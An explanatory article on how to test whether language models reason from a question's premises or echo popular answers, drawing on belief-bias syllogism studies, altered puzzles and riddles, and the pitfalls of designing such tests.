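# How to tell whether a language model reasons or repeats popular opinion

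## What it means for a model to reason or to echo

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. When people ask one about contracts, symptoms or moral dilemmas, it often gives the answer that most people would have given. The wording of that answer can be identical whether the model worked it out from the details of the question or repeated what its training text contains most often, largely regardless of those details.

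Questions that depart from the usual case help distinguish reasoning from repetition, because repeating the usual answer goes wrong there, while reasoning can still reach the right one. By late 2026 AI systems had proved theorems that nobody had proved before, so there is little doubt that models can reason. But a model may not have reasoned its way to a particular answer, and this is hardest to tell in law, morals and philosophy, where few of the many opinions can be checked against an answer key.

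### How a model comes by its answers

Training begins with a very large body of text, mostly web pages, along with textbooks, academic papers and computer code. Given a stretch of this text, the network assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A training program then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, so that the token that actually came next gets a slightly higher probability, and moves on to the next stretch. Researchers call this stage pre-training and the resulting network a base model, which can only continue text.

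A network scores best at this task when its probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If six in ten passages that pose a certain question answer it "yes", and nothing earlier in those passages distinguishes them from the other four, the ideal prediction gives "yes" a probability of 0.6. But experimenters often have the model output its most probable token, and it then answers "yes" every time, though only 60% of the passages do.

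The procedure for training a base model does not aim at correct answers. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) point out in *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* that good textbooks print wrong answers on purpose to explain the mistake. A base model that picks the wrong option in a multiple-choice question and then explains why it is wrong has still predicted text well.

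Post-training changes the training target. It usually starts with pairs of requests and good responses, from which the network learns to produce the response. Next, human judges or other models pick the better of two responses, and training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, describe a later addition, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answer or its intermediate steps and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. These methods can favor different answers, because a program that checks a sum accepts the right result however unpopular it is, while human judges are influenced by their own opinions. No such program exists for most moral questions.

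Many current models also write out a chain of thought, a stretch of reasoning text, before they answer. A network performs a fixed number of layers of computation for each token, so in a single pass it cannot carry out a procedure whose length has to grow with the problem. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains that writing gets around this limit because the model can record a partial result, read it back as input and continue from there. In an idealised analysis cited in the paper, a transformer (the standard type of network) that may write t(n) tokens on an input of length n can simulate any computation of t(n) steps. The written steps make long reasoning possible, but they may not describe the process that produced the answer.

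### Two explanations of one answer

Reasoning means reaching an answer by steps that depend on the premises, so a relevant change in the premises changes the answer. Echoing means giving an answer because it is common in the training text, regardless of the question's premises. Both terms describe how a model produced a particular answer. The same model may reason about a tax problem and echo popular opinion on a moral dilemma, so it is a mistake to start by sorting models into those that reason and those that echo.

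Suppose a lease requires one month's notice, a tenant gives five weeks', and a model is asked whether that was enough. If one month is also the usual rule in the training text, where five weeks' notice is nearly always enough, reasoning and echoing both produce "yes". If the lease requires two months instead, reasoning produces "no", but echoing still produces "yes" because five weeks is still nearly always enough in the training text.

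By contrast, a reasoned answer should stay the same when only the wording changes, for example when the tenant has a different name or the lease is called a rental agreement. An echoed answer may change, depending on whether the new wording resembles different training text. One can also keep the premises and vary how common the answer is, say by putting the same question to a model whose training text comes from a country where two months is the norm. A reasoned answer should again stay the same, while an echoed one should follow the training text.

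The two-month lease question is divergent, meaning that its valid answer differs from its popular answer. The popular answer is the one that a specified group of people gives most often, or the one that appears most often in a specified body of text, and the two can differ. In the Monty Hall problem, a game-show host who knows where the prize is opens a losing door and offers the contestant the chance to switch. Most people new to the puzzle think that switching makes no difference, but in most of what has been written about it, the answer is that switching wins two times in three. A model that recommends switching is therefore giving the most common answer in the text, which is not the most common answer among people new to the puzzle.

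Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, puts the prediction about wording into a formula. Write κ(·|x) for the probabilities that a model assigns to the possible continuations of a question x, and t(x) for a rewording that preserves the logic. The model is approximately invariant if, for every such rewording,

V(κ(·|x), κ(·|t(x))) ≤ ε

where V, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of outcomes. A small ε proves little by itself. A model that answered "yes" to everything would score a perfect zero. Højer adds a second condition, that a conclusion which follows by a logical rule should get a probability close to 1, and the always-yes model would fail that one as soon as the right answer was "no".

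Changing a prompt's premises can reveal that a model reaches valid conclusions by copying a pattern, as an experiment by Chan and colleagues shows. They wrote 7,600 prompts like "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," where "Sam made dinner" follows. For each they wrote a twin whose second premise was "Sam made dinner", from which it does not follow that Ann had lunch. They gave both sets to 13 base models with between 0.5 and 32 billion weights. Most of the models completed most prompts of both kinds with the name that had appeared only once, followed by the words that had come after it. This pattern gives the correct conclusion for the valid prompts, so a test with only those prompts would have made the models appear to reason logically.

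The experiment covers only base models, and its authors warn against extending its results to models after post-training. The models continued a pattern in the prompt, which is neither reasoning nor echoing, since there is no popular opinion about Ann's lunch. A test that considers only reasoning and echoing can mistake a third process like this for one of the two.

Researchers define reasoning differently. Mondorf and Plank (2024), in *Beyond Accuracy*, apply the term to any process of drawing conclusions from available information. Nwadike and colleagues use a much stricter definition, in which reasoning is a search. The model starts from the concepts in the question and moves through intermediate ones until it finds a connection to an answer, and what it has found so far determines which step it takes next and when it stops. They separate this from memorisation, which reproduces a text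 almost exactly, and from what they call comprehension, a learned association that holds when the wording changes. Their example of comprehension is a quiz question that nobody needs a chain of steps to answer, in which Sammy wants to go where the people are and the options include a desert, a race track and "populated areas".

Echoing covers what they call memorisation and much of what they call comprehension. The two definitions disagree on borderline cases. Comparing five weeks with two months takes one short step, so it may not count as reasoning under the search definition, even though the answer depends on the premises in the right way. Conversely, a model could search long and adaptively for an argument to support a conclusion it was going to give anyway. This would count as search, but changing the premises would not change the conclusion. Dependence on the premises seems the better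 criterion for judging whether an answer was determined by the premises or by its popularity. The search definition is more useful for working out what a hard problem requires of a model.

### Why agreement with the majority proves little

Suppose a model that reasons gives the popular answer to an ordinary question 95% of the time, with a few slips, and a model that echoes gives it 98% of the time. When a researcher sees the popular answer, she can use Bayes' rule to update her odds that the model reasons. She multiplies her prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that answer if the model reasons divided by its probability if the model echoes. Here the ratio is 0.95/0.98, or about 0.97. If she started at even odds, her probability that the model reasons falls only from 50% to about 49%.

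Suppose the valid answer to a question differs from the popular one. If a model would give the valid answer 80% of the time by reasoning and 10% of the time by echoing popular opinion, then getting the valid answer multiplies the odds that the model reasoned rather than echoed by eight.

| Question and answer seen | If reasoning | If echoing | Ratio | Chance of reasoning, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
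| Ordinary, popular answer | 95% | 98% | 0.97 | 49% |
| Ordinary, any other answer | 5% | 2% | 2.5 | 71% |
| Divergent, valid answer | 80% | 10% | 8 | 89% |
| Divergent, any other answer | 20% | 90% | 0.22 | 18% |

The percentages are invented, but the conclusion does not depend on them. Both explanations predict the popular answer to an ordinary question with high probability, so the ratio of the two probabilities must be near one. Asking more ordinary questions helps little, since twenty popular answers to twenty of them multiply the odds by about 0.54, which is a smaller shift than a single failure on a divergent question produces. Even that figure holds only if the same process produced all twenty answers and its errors were independent.

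The 10% figure needs the most scrutiny. A model that echoes will sometimes give the valid answer to a divergent question, because its training text includes minority views too. If the valid answer is well enough known that echoing produces it 40% of the time, the ratio drops from eight to two. A leaked answer key would lower the ratio in a similar way. Even a ratio of eight doesn't settle the question, since a researcher who began at nine to one against reasoning would still put the odds of reasoning slightly below even.

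### When the majority is worth listening to

So far popular opinion has appeared only as a source of error. Often it is good evidence, and a sensible reasoner uses it. The classic argument is the jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Let 101 voters decide a yes-or-no question, each with a 60% chance of being right, independently of the rest. The chance that the majority is right is the sum, over every k from 51 to 101, of

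C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101−k)

where C(101, k) counts the ways of choosing which k voters are right. The sum comes to about 98%. One can see why without adding it up: on average 60.6 voters get it right, with a standard deviation of about 4.9, so a wrong majority requires a shortfall of roughly two standard deviations. Individually these voters are barely better than a coin, and together they are close to reliable.

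Condorcet's result assumes that voters judge independently. Suppose that 50 of the 101 voters copy one other voter. Those 51 identical votes form a majority, so the majority is right only 60% of the time, as often as the voter who was copied. If the 101 opinions come from five independent sources, each copied about equally often, the majority is right 68% of the time. Training text contains a lot of copying, in news agency stories, encyclopedia entries and textbook examples, and counting how often an opinion appears treats each copy as a separate vote. People can also make the same mistake without copying each other, when a question invites it. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, Condorcet's arithmetic makes the majority wrong 98% of the time. Good divergent questions tend to be ones that invite a shared mistake.

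Deferring to a majority can therefore be reasoning, if the deference depends on the right things. A researcher could tell a model that 101 surveyors inspected a bridge separately and most judged it safe, then tell it that 100 of them had signed the first surveyor's report. If the model's confidence drops, it used the surveyors' agreement as a premise. If only the size of the majority affects its answer, it has at best counted opinions. Condorcet's theorem, where it applies, is a reason to expect an echoed answer to be correct, but not to think that the model worked it out.

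### Can behaviour settle the matter?

All of these predictions concern what a model outputs. The philosopher Ned Block argued in his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that no amount of output could prove that a machine is intelligent. He imagined programmers who list every sensible conversation that two parties could type within an hour, with one side's lines modelled on what his Aunt Bertha might answer. The machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and types its next line. It would handle changed premises flawlessly, because the list includes the changed versions too. Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers had done all the thinking in advance. He compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other, so that his brilliant moves only echo their intelligence.

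Block estimated that his machine would have to store around 10^1500 conversations, which nobody could build. He didn't think this mattered, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence, and a logically possible counterexample is enough for that. He seems to be right about the definition. But someone testing an actual model knows that it has to fit inside the universe, and Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, calculated how soon Block's machine would fail under that limit. He took a physical estimate of the universe's storage capacity, 10^120 bits, and generously raised it to 10^200. The storage a lookup table needs grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, a point that *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) also emphasizes, and English carries about one bit per character. Around 670 characters of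 freely varied conversation, less than a minute of talk, would therefore exhaust the largest possible table.

The reply many find most natural is that reasoning is simply generalising to new cases. *Representation in large language models* (2025) observes that a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 cannot give 13 × 12, while a short procedure for multiplying can. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, turns this contrast into a definition by dividing the logarithm of the number of independent answers a system can give by the length of the system's full description. For a lookup table, this ratio shrinks towards zero as the table grows. In Choi's terms, a system "knows" a domain if its description stays the same length while the number of its answers increases without limit.

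A circuit that adds numbers of a fixed width fails Choi's standard because wider numbers need more gates, even though the circuit gets each sum by carrying digits correctly. That seems too strict for judging a single answer, since the circuit used the digits in the way that matters. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, challenges Block on different grounds. An automatic procedure could turn an intelligent program into a giant table without programmers composing the replies, and McDermott sees no reason to rule out that the table inherits the program's intelligence.

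In a 2020 paper, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known argument aimed specifically at language models. They imagined two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who exchange messages over an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns of the messages without ever seeing what they are about, and then poses as one of the islanders. It can handle small talk, but when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it can't give a useful answer. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning.

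Whether the octopus understands "bear" is a question about reference, which can be left open here because some reasoning doesn't depend on it. If all daxes are blickets and Tim is a dax, anyone can conclude that Tim is a blicket without having met a dax. The octopus story also predicts that models will fail on new problems, and that prediction has held up poorly. Kempt and Lavie grant that models lack grounding in the world but hold that imitating a person who thinks aloud, then testing and revising the result, is itself a form of reasoning. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) takes the sceptical view that model output resembles inference to an explanation because the training text is full of people's explanations, and that a model given "smoke" outputs "fire" because the two words often appear together. One can test this claim by adding a theatre and a smoke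 machine to the question and checking whether the model still answers "fire".

Højer's scepticism is harder to test. He describes a language model as a Markov process, which maps a bounded context to probabilities for the next token, and infers that its apparent logic consists of regularities picked up from data. But a program that adds correctly within a fixed memory also fits this description, so the description doesn't show how the model computes those probabilities. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), a survey of evidence from models' behaviour and internals, had already argued, with qualifications, against the view that models are approximate lookup tables.

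### Mixed cases

Most answers draw on both reasoning and memorisation. *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, an essay on GPT-4-era models, quotes Wu and colleagues as saying that the two "can co-exist in a continuum", and reports that some earlier models did arithmetic better with numbers that appeared often in their training text. A single network can also move from memorising to reasoning. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes an experiment on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, in which a network first memorised its training examples, then learned a general method, and finally dropped the memorised answers.

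The most common mixture of reasoning and echoing is applying a learned method to a new problem. Applying the method still takes reasoning, even though the method itself is second-hand. A clerk who has done ten thousand long divisions still has to use the digits of the next one, and if they change, so does the result. Nwadike and colleagues would not call such practiced work reasoning. They suggest that a model which has seen three mathematics problems of some type may have to search for the solution to the fourth, but that after ten thousand it can solve the next by completing a pattern, like muscle memory.

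A model can also reason from an echoed premise. If the lease question omits the notice period, a model may assume the usual month and correctly infer from it that five weeks is enough. If the question states the two-month notice period, a "no" shows that the model can set aside the usual rule when the question overrides it.

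## Writing questions on which the valid answer is unpopular

Long before language models existed, psychologists used questions whose valid answer is unpopular to measure belief bias in people. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument valid because its conclusion is believable. The same basic design works for language models.

### Crossing validity with belief

An argument is valid if its conclusion has to be true whenever its premises are. Valid and invalid arguments can each have a true or false conclusion, which gives four kinds of argument. *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) tested how much weight people give to validity and to the truth of the conclusion. It used syllogisms, which draw a conclusion from two premises that share a term. The examples below appear in a recent test of language models, *Understanding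 Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025).

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All birds have feathers. Robins are birds. Therefore robins have feathers. | All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales walk. |
| Invalid | All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers. | All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. Therefore mice are insects. |

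Every statement in the rose argument is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Replacing "roses" with "cows" keeps both premises true but makes the conclusion false. The whale and rose arguments are the divergent questions, because anyone who goes by belief alone gets them wrong. A test also needs the robin and mouse arguments, because without them a model could get full marks by always contradicting common belief.

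Evans and colleagues found that logic and belief both substantially affected whether people accepted a conclusion, and that belief mattered more when the argument was invalid. Futility Closet's *Logic and Belief* (2015), a popular account of the study, reports that 92% of people accepted a believable conclusion whether or not it followed, while 46% accepted an unbelievable conclusion that followed and 8% accepted one that didn't.

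*The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning* (Newstead, Pollard and colleagues) describes two explanations for this pattern. People may look at the conclusion first and check the logic only if the conclusion seems false. Or they may misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily, and rely on belief when the premises allow the conclusion but don't prove it. If the first explanation is right, accepting a believable conclusion would be echoing, even for someone who reasons well about unbelievable ones.

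### Reading the four acceptance rates

Suppose a model accepts arguments of the four kinds at the following rates, which are invented for illustration.

| | Believable | Unbelievable | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 96% | 80% | 16 | 1.79 |
| Invalid | 50% | 14% | 36 | 1.82 |

The model accepts 88% of valid arguments on average and 32% of invalid ones, a validity effect of 56 points. It accepts 73% of believable conclusions and 47% of unbelievable ones, a belief effect of 26 points. Validity therefore affects the model's answers about twice as much as believability does.

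Believability affects the acceptance of valid and invalid arguments about equally when the effect is measured in log-odds. The gap in acceptance rates is smaller for valid arguments, at 16 points against 36, but a rate of 80% can rise by only 20 points. Log-odds have no such ceiling. The log-odds of a rate p are ln(p/(1−p)), the natural logarithm of the odds of acceptance. For valid arguments, believability raises the acceptance rate from 80% to 96%, and so the odds from 4:1 to 24:1. This multiplies the odds by 6 and increases the log-odds by 1.79. For invalid arguments, the odds rise from 14:86 to 1:1, which multiplies them by 6.1 and increases the log-odds by 1.82.

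A model would produce such numbers if it scored each argument's validity, accepted those above some threshold, and lowered the threshold by a fixed amount when the conclusion was believable. It would then distinguish valid from invalid arguments equally well whether or not their conclusions were believable. Psychologists have long disputed whether people work this way. *The neural correlates of belief bias* reports that reanalyses based on this idea concluded that believability mainly makes people readier to answer "valid", though a later study found that it also affected accuracy under some conditions, such as complex syllogisms and unlimited time.

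Changing the scale doesn't remove every interaction. In Futility Closet's figures, the belief gap in log-odds is 2.6 for valid arguments and 4.9 for invalid ones. Experimenters should therefore publish all four rates so that readers can compare the gaps on either scale.

### Belief bias in language models

*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues, 2022) was an early report of belief bias in models, which researchers usually call a content effect. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reviews later work. Lampinen and colleagues found the effect in syllogisms and in the Wason selection task, where participants choose which cards to turn over to check a rule. When Bertolazzi and colleagues gave models several conclusions to choose from, the models favoured plausible ones whether or not they followed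 from the premises. Balappanawar and colleagues found similar errors with other rules of propositional logic.

Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models, including some that write out their reasoning before answering. They wrote 40 syllogisms and made three more versions of each, one with invented words such as "blargs" and "zimons", one with the premises in reverse order and one with both changes. The models had to answer "correct" or "incorrect" under four kinds of prompt and three randomness settings. The researchers measured belief bias as accuracy on questions where logic and belief agree minus accuracy on questions where the two conflict.

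On average, the models scored 10.8 points higher where logic and belief agreed than where they conflicted, and 12 of the 14 models showed a gap in that direction. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 100% where they agreed and 98.6% where they conflicted. The "Thinking" version of Qwen3-Next scored 86.3% and 58.3%, a gap of 28 points. At the other extreme, Gemma 3 27B scored 13.7 points higher on the conflicting questions.

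These larger gaps are misleading because the two groups of questions differ in how often the right answer is "incorrect". Poddar and colleagues counted conclusions about blargs as unbelievable, which put 122 of the 160 syllogisms in that category. Their totals imply that the right answer is "incorrect" for 64 of the 82 questions where logic and belief agree, but for only 20 of the 78 where they conflict. A program that answered "incorrect" to every question without reading it would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, an apparent belief bias of 52 points.

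Qwen3-Next Thinking behaved rather like that program. It accepted only 43% of the valid arguments and almost none of the invalid ones. If belief had no effect on which arguments it accepted, it would have scored about 87% and 57% at those rates, a gap of 30 points, so its actual gap of 28 points is not evidence of belief bias. Gemma did the opposite, accepting 93% of the valid arguments and over half of the invalid ones. The same calculation predicts a gap of about −25 points for Gemma. Its actual gap was −14 points, which suggests that belief did influence it, in the usual direction.

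A better measure compares only arguments with the same right answer. SemEval, a series of competitions in which research teams test their programs on shared data, used such a measure in 2026 for a task on syllogisms in 12 languages. The measure takes the difference in accuracy between plausible and implausible conclusions separately for valid and invalid arguments, then averages the two differences. With the invented rates above, this gives (16 + 36)/2 = 26 points. A program that always answered "invalid" would score zero. A divergent question can sound natural, as in this training item from the competition: not all canines are fish, no fish are mammals, therefore every canine is a mammal.

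### Measuring how popular an answer is

For most questions in law or morals, a researcher may guess wrong about which answer is popular, and then the valid answer and the popular answer don't differ as intended. A survey is unnecessary only when the popular answer is obvious, such as that whales don't walk. Researchers can measure an answer's popularity in three ways.

A survey records what share of a named population gives each answer to a question. This is the right measure if the worry is that a model repeats public opinion. But a model learns from text, and the people who write about a subject may disagree with the public, as they do about the Monty Hall problem.

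Counting statements in a large body of text gives a closer estimate of what the model learned from. An article that debunks a myth usually states it first, so simple searches miscount, and someone has to classify which side each passage takes. Copies should normally count, although they wouldn't count as separate votes in Condorcet's jury theorem, because a sentence that appears a thousand times in the training data has a thousand chances to influence the model. Developers often remove duplicates before training, which complicates the count. Few companies publish their training text, so the researcher usually has to count in some other collection and hope that it is similar.

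The third method asks a base model and records the probability it gives to each answer. Since one answer can take many wordings, its probability is a sum,

P(answer | question) = Σ P(wording | question)

over all wordings that express it. Leaving some out distorts the result, because a base model may spread an opinion over ten phrasings and concentrate the opposite opinion in one. Base models also favour some answer words whatever the question. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, cite earlier work on both problems, including a correction for the second, which estimates the preference from an input without content and divides it out. Suppose a base model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2 after the real question, but 0.5 and 0.1 after an empty one. The corrected scores are 1.2 for "yes" and 2 for "no",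 so the answer that the question itself favours is "no".

The base model's prompt should contain the question without its premises, which for the whale argument is just whether whales walk. If the prompt includes the whole syllogism, the model's probabilities may reflect the reasoning that the test is supposed to detect, as well as popular opinion. Ideally, the base model should also be the one from which the developer made the model under test, but companies often keep those private.

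When the measures of popularity disagree, which one to use depends on the hypothesis. Text counts and base-model probabilities suit the hypothesis that a model repeats its training text. Recording how popular each wrong answer is also helps, because a model that repeats its training text should fail more often as the wrong answer becomes more common.

### Popular falsehoods

The best-known collection of questions with popular wrong answers is TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released in 2021. Its 817 questions cover superstitions, conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The best model they tested gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful, which makes sense if they had learned to predict popular text more accurately.

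A weakness of the collection as a test of reasoning is that fact-checkers have written about most of these misconceptions, so a model can give the true answer by repeating what they wrote. A high score shows that the model avoids the falsehoods, but not whether it reached the true answers by reasoning.

Adding premises can turn a popular falsehood into a test of reasoning. A researcher could describe an invented study in which arthritis affects 10% of people who crack their knuckles and 10% of people who don't, then ask whether the study found a higher rate among the knuckle-crackers. A second version would raise the first figure to 20%. A model that repeats the myth will answer "yes" both times, and one that repeats the fact-checkers' correction will answer "no" both times. Only a model that uses the figures will answer "no" to the first version and "yes" to the second. The question shouldn't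 presuppose the myth, as "Why does cracking your knuckles cause arthritis?" does. Hasan and colleagues cite evidence that models tend to accept false presuppositions, and a model that accepts one may just be agreeing with the person who asked.

### Famous puzzles with one detail changed

Changing a detail of a famous puzzle can make its well-known solution wrong. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) does this with 97 puzzles, changing as few words as possible to make each one trivially easy.

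In one of the originals, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? They can't. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the third by 2, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by 3. For all the chameleons to end up one colour, the other two counts must both reach zero, so the difference between them must start as a multiple of 3. The differences between 13, 15 and 17 are 2, 2 and 4, and none of these is a multiple of 3. The altered version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one, and they all end up maroon.

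Most models did much worse on the easy versions. GPT-4o solved 75.3% of the original puzzles and 19.6% of the easy ones. Models that reason at length before answering had smaller but still substantial drops, from 93.8% to 62.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 87.6% to 74.2% for o3.

A drop like this could mean that the altered puzzles were badly written or that the models couldn't solve them in any wording. To check, Malek and colleagues moved 64 of the puzzles to new settings and kept the logic the same. For example, the chameleons became fans of three football clubs, and when fans of two different clubs meet, both switch to the third.

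| Model | Original | Altered | Altered, new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

All nine models in this comparison did better in the new setting, by 5 to 19 points, so the familiar wording was part of what misled them. But o1 recovered only 9 of the 27 points it had lost. The other 18 are hard to interpret, because a puzzle about football fans may still resemble the chameleon puzzle closely enough to bring back its solution. On these 64 puzzles, o3 lost no points from the alteration, and its 5-point gain in the new setting amounts to about three questions.

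The researchers also read the written solutions and found steps left over from the original puzzle in 76 of GPT-4o's 97 answers, 38 of o1's and 34 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Some of those answers were correct. On the altered chameleon puzzle, o1 said "yes", but it got there by working through the old argument about remainders and finding no contradiction. A score based only on final answers would not show that o1 never mentioned the obvious point that purple and yellow could pair off.

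In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) made the same kind of change to 30 riddles and added a human comparison group. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which makes sense without a trick. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered every question ten times. They got 84.9% of the genuine riddles right and 50.7% of the altered ones, while 100 adults got 50.5% and 80.5% right. Looking for a trick caused 90.8% of the models' errors on altered riddles.

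The study includes a rough test of whether familiarity caused the errors. The researchers gave each model the first 40% of a genuine riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Models were more likely to solve the riddles they had memorised better, but less likely to solve the altered versions of those riddles, where the odds of a correct answer were multiplied by 0.76. A model that repeats popular answers should show this pattern.

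One objection is that expecting a trick is sensible when nearly every question of this form has one. Fascendini and colleagues accept that such questions usually have a trick, but reply that the models still failed to check whether this one needed it. That seems right for the cowboy riddle, which can be solved by simply counting from Friday. The more serious limitation is that none of the models used extended reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro still answered 91% of riddles correctly across both kinds, and the results for o3 suggest that extended reasoning would have helped the other models.

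### Mapping a new puzzle onto an old one

It is normal to solve a new puzzle by recognising an old one in it. Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, argue that this is distinct from both plain memory and reasoning from the particulars of the case. They call it reduction (in a revised version, pattern-based reasoning). The solver maps a problem x onto a problem f(x) with a known solution, and memorisation is the special case f(x) = x.

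The test case is the muddy children puzzle. Several children can see each other's foreheads but not their own. Their father announces that at least one forehead is muddy, then asks in repeated rounds whether each child knows if their own is. If two are muddy, each of them sees one muddy forehead and cannot answer in the first round. When the other doesn't answer either, each realises that the other must also see a muddy forehead, so both know in the second round. In general, if k foreheads are muddy and the father announces that at least q are, the muddy children know in round k − q + 1 and the clean ones know a round later.

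Gabay and colleagues changed the story, for example to gymnasts waiting to hear who had reached an Olympic final, and separately changed who could see whom. The new stories made little difference. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Qwen3 reasoning model all scored above 0.99 out of 1 on both old and new stories. When each participant could see only some of the others, scores fell to between 0.34 and 0.61.

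Part of that fall must come from difficulty, because the formula no longer works with partial sight. In these puzzles at least 8 of 10 participants had the property, which leaves 56 possible combinations, and the solver has to rule out those that conflict with the answers in each round. A model that reasoned flawlessly about easy cases might still fail here. In *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, Beyer and Reed separate the two factors by disguising the wording of two well-known grid puzzles in one set and varying the size and difficulty of new puzzles in another.

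Comparing the stories at equal difficulty is more informative. With partial sight, GPT-5 scored 0.34 in the classic stories and 0.56 in the new ones, and Gemini and Qwen also did somewhat better in the new stories. The familiar setting apparently led these models towards the standard solution even though it no longer applied. The small GPT-5-nano did worse in the new stories, scoring 0.08 compared with 0.28 in the classic ones.

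Successfully reducing a new puzzle to a familiar one counts as reasoning, as long division does, because the model must still carry over the number announced, the round and what the gymnast knows about the others. Reduction becomes echoing when the model carries over the old answer and misses a premise that stops it from following. A test should therefore include cases where the reduction works and others where it fails.

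### Faults in the questions

Some models tend to give the same answer whatever the question, and in a badly balanced test this can look like reasoning or belief bias. Hasan and colleagues tested 29 models, most of them open-weight, on inferences with words like "probably" and "might". For example, if Savir will probably be at the party, it follows that Savir might be there. But if Savir will probably come and Ashwin will probably come, it doesn't follow that both probably will, since two independent chances of 60% make a joint chance of 36%. Ten of the 13 inference patterns are valid, so a model that always answered "yes" would be correct on about 77% of them.

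To expose this, they asked each question both as "Is it true that...?" and as "Is it false that...?", which reverses the right answer. They then measured each model's accuracy separately on questions where "yes" is right and questions where "no" is right, and used the lower of the two as its score. A model that always says "yes" gets zero. Only 9 of the 29 models beat chance on this score. The lease question can be protected in the same way by asking both whether five weeks' notice was enough and whether it was too short, for a lease that requires one month and for a lease that requires two.

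The direction of a bias can be hard to establish. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, put mostly legal questions to five models in several forms, including a neutral choice such as "valid" or "void". The paper concluded that in English the models lean towards the word "no", whatever it means in context, whereas people lean towards agreeing. The counts fit two other explanations better: the models may tend to reject statements put to them, or the neutral question may have drawn them to the option it named first. Given the neutral choice, GPT-4o picked the first option 2,129 times out of 3,394. If it were consistent, it would have said "yes" 2,129 times when asked whether it agreed that the first option was right, and "no" 2,129 times when asked whether it *disagreed*. It said "yes" only 1,417 times and "no" only 1,476 times, so both wordings made it reject the statement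 more often. The other four models shifted the same way.

Negative questions can be ambiguous. Someone who thinks a claim is correct may answer "yes" to "Is it not correct that...?", though the literal answer is "no". Hasan and colleagues found that replacing "incorrect" with "not correct" and similar changes could move accuracy by up to 64 points. Open questions can be ambiguous too. One altered riddle asks what is not full of holes and can still hold water, which describes almost any container. When Fascendini and colleagues accepted every logically sound answer instead of only the expected one, people's score on the genuine riddles rose from 36.7% to 50.5%. It helps to have several people answer each question independently and to drop or rewrite the ones on which they disagree with the answer key.

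Researchers should also score answers only against the question they asked. Poddar and colleagues asked models only about validity, but also scored the responses as judgements of plausibility. They concluded from the best models' score of 52% that these models struggle to judge plausibility. But a model that judged validity perfectly would score 51% on plausibility, because validity and plausibility agree on 82 of the 160 syllogisms.

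Easy questions stop being informative once models get nearly all of them right. Gemini 2.5 Pro's belief bias of 1.4 points comes from about 13 wrong answers out of 936, and since each syllogism appeared 12 times, one or two badly worded syllogisms could account for most of the errors. At 100% accuracy the log-odds are infinite, so accuracies can't be compared on that scale. Longer arguments with more premises leave room for belief to affect the answers.

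A model may also infer that it is being tested with trick questions. Asking "How is this possible?" about a cowboy's weekend stay suggests that something is odd, even when the stay is ordinary. If every question in a set is divergent, a model can do well by rejecting the obvious answer. Mixing in ordinary questions that look similar prevents this, and a plainer wording ("On what day did he leave?") shows how much the hint contributed.

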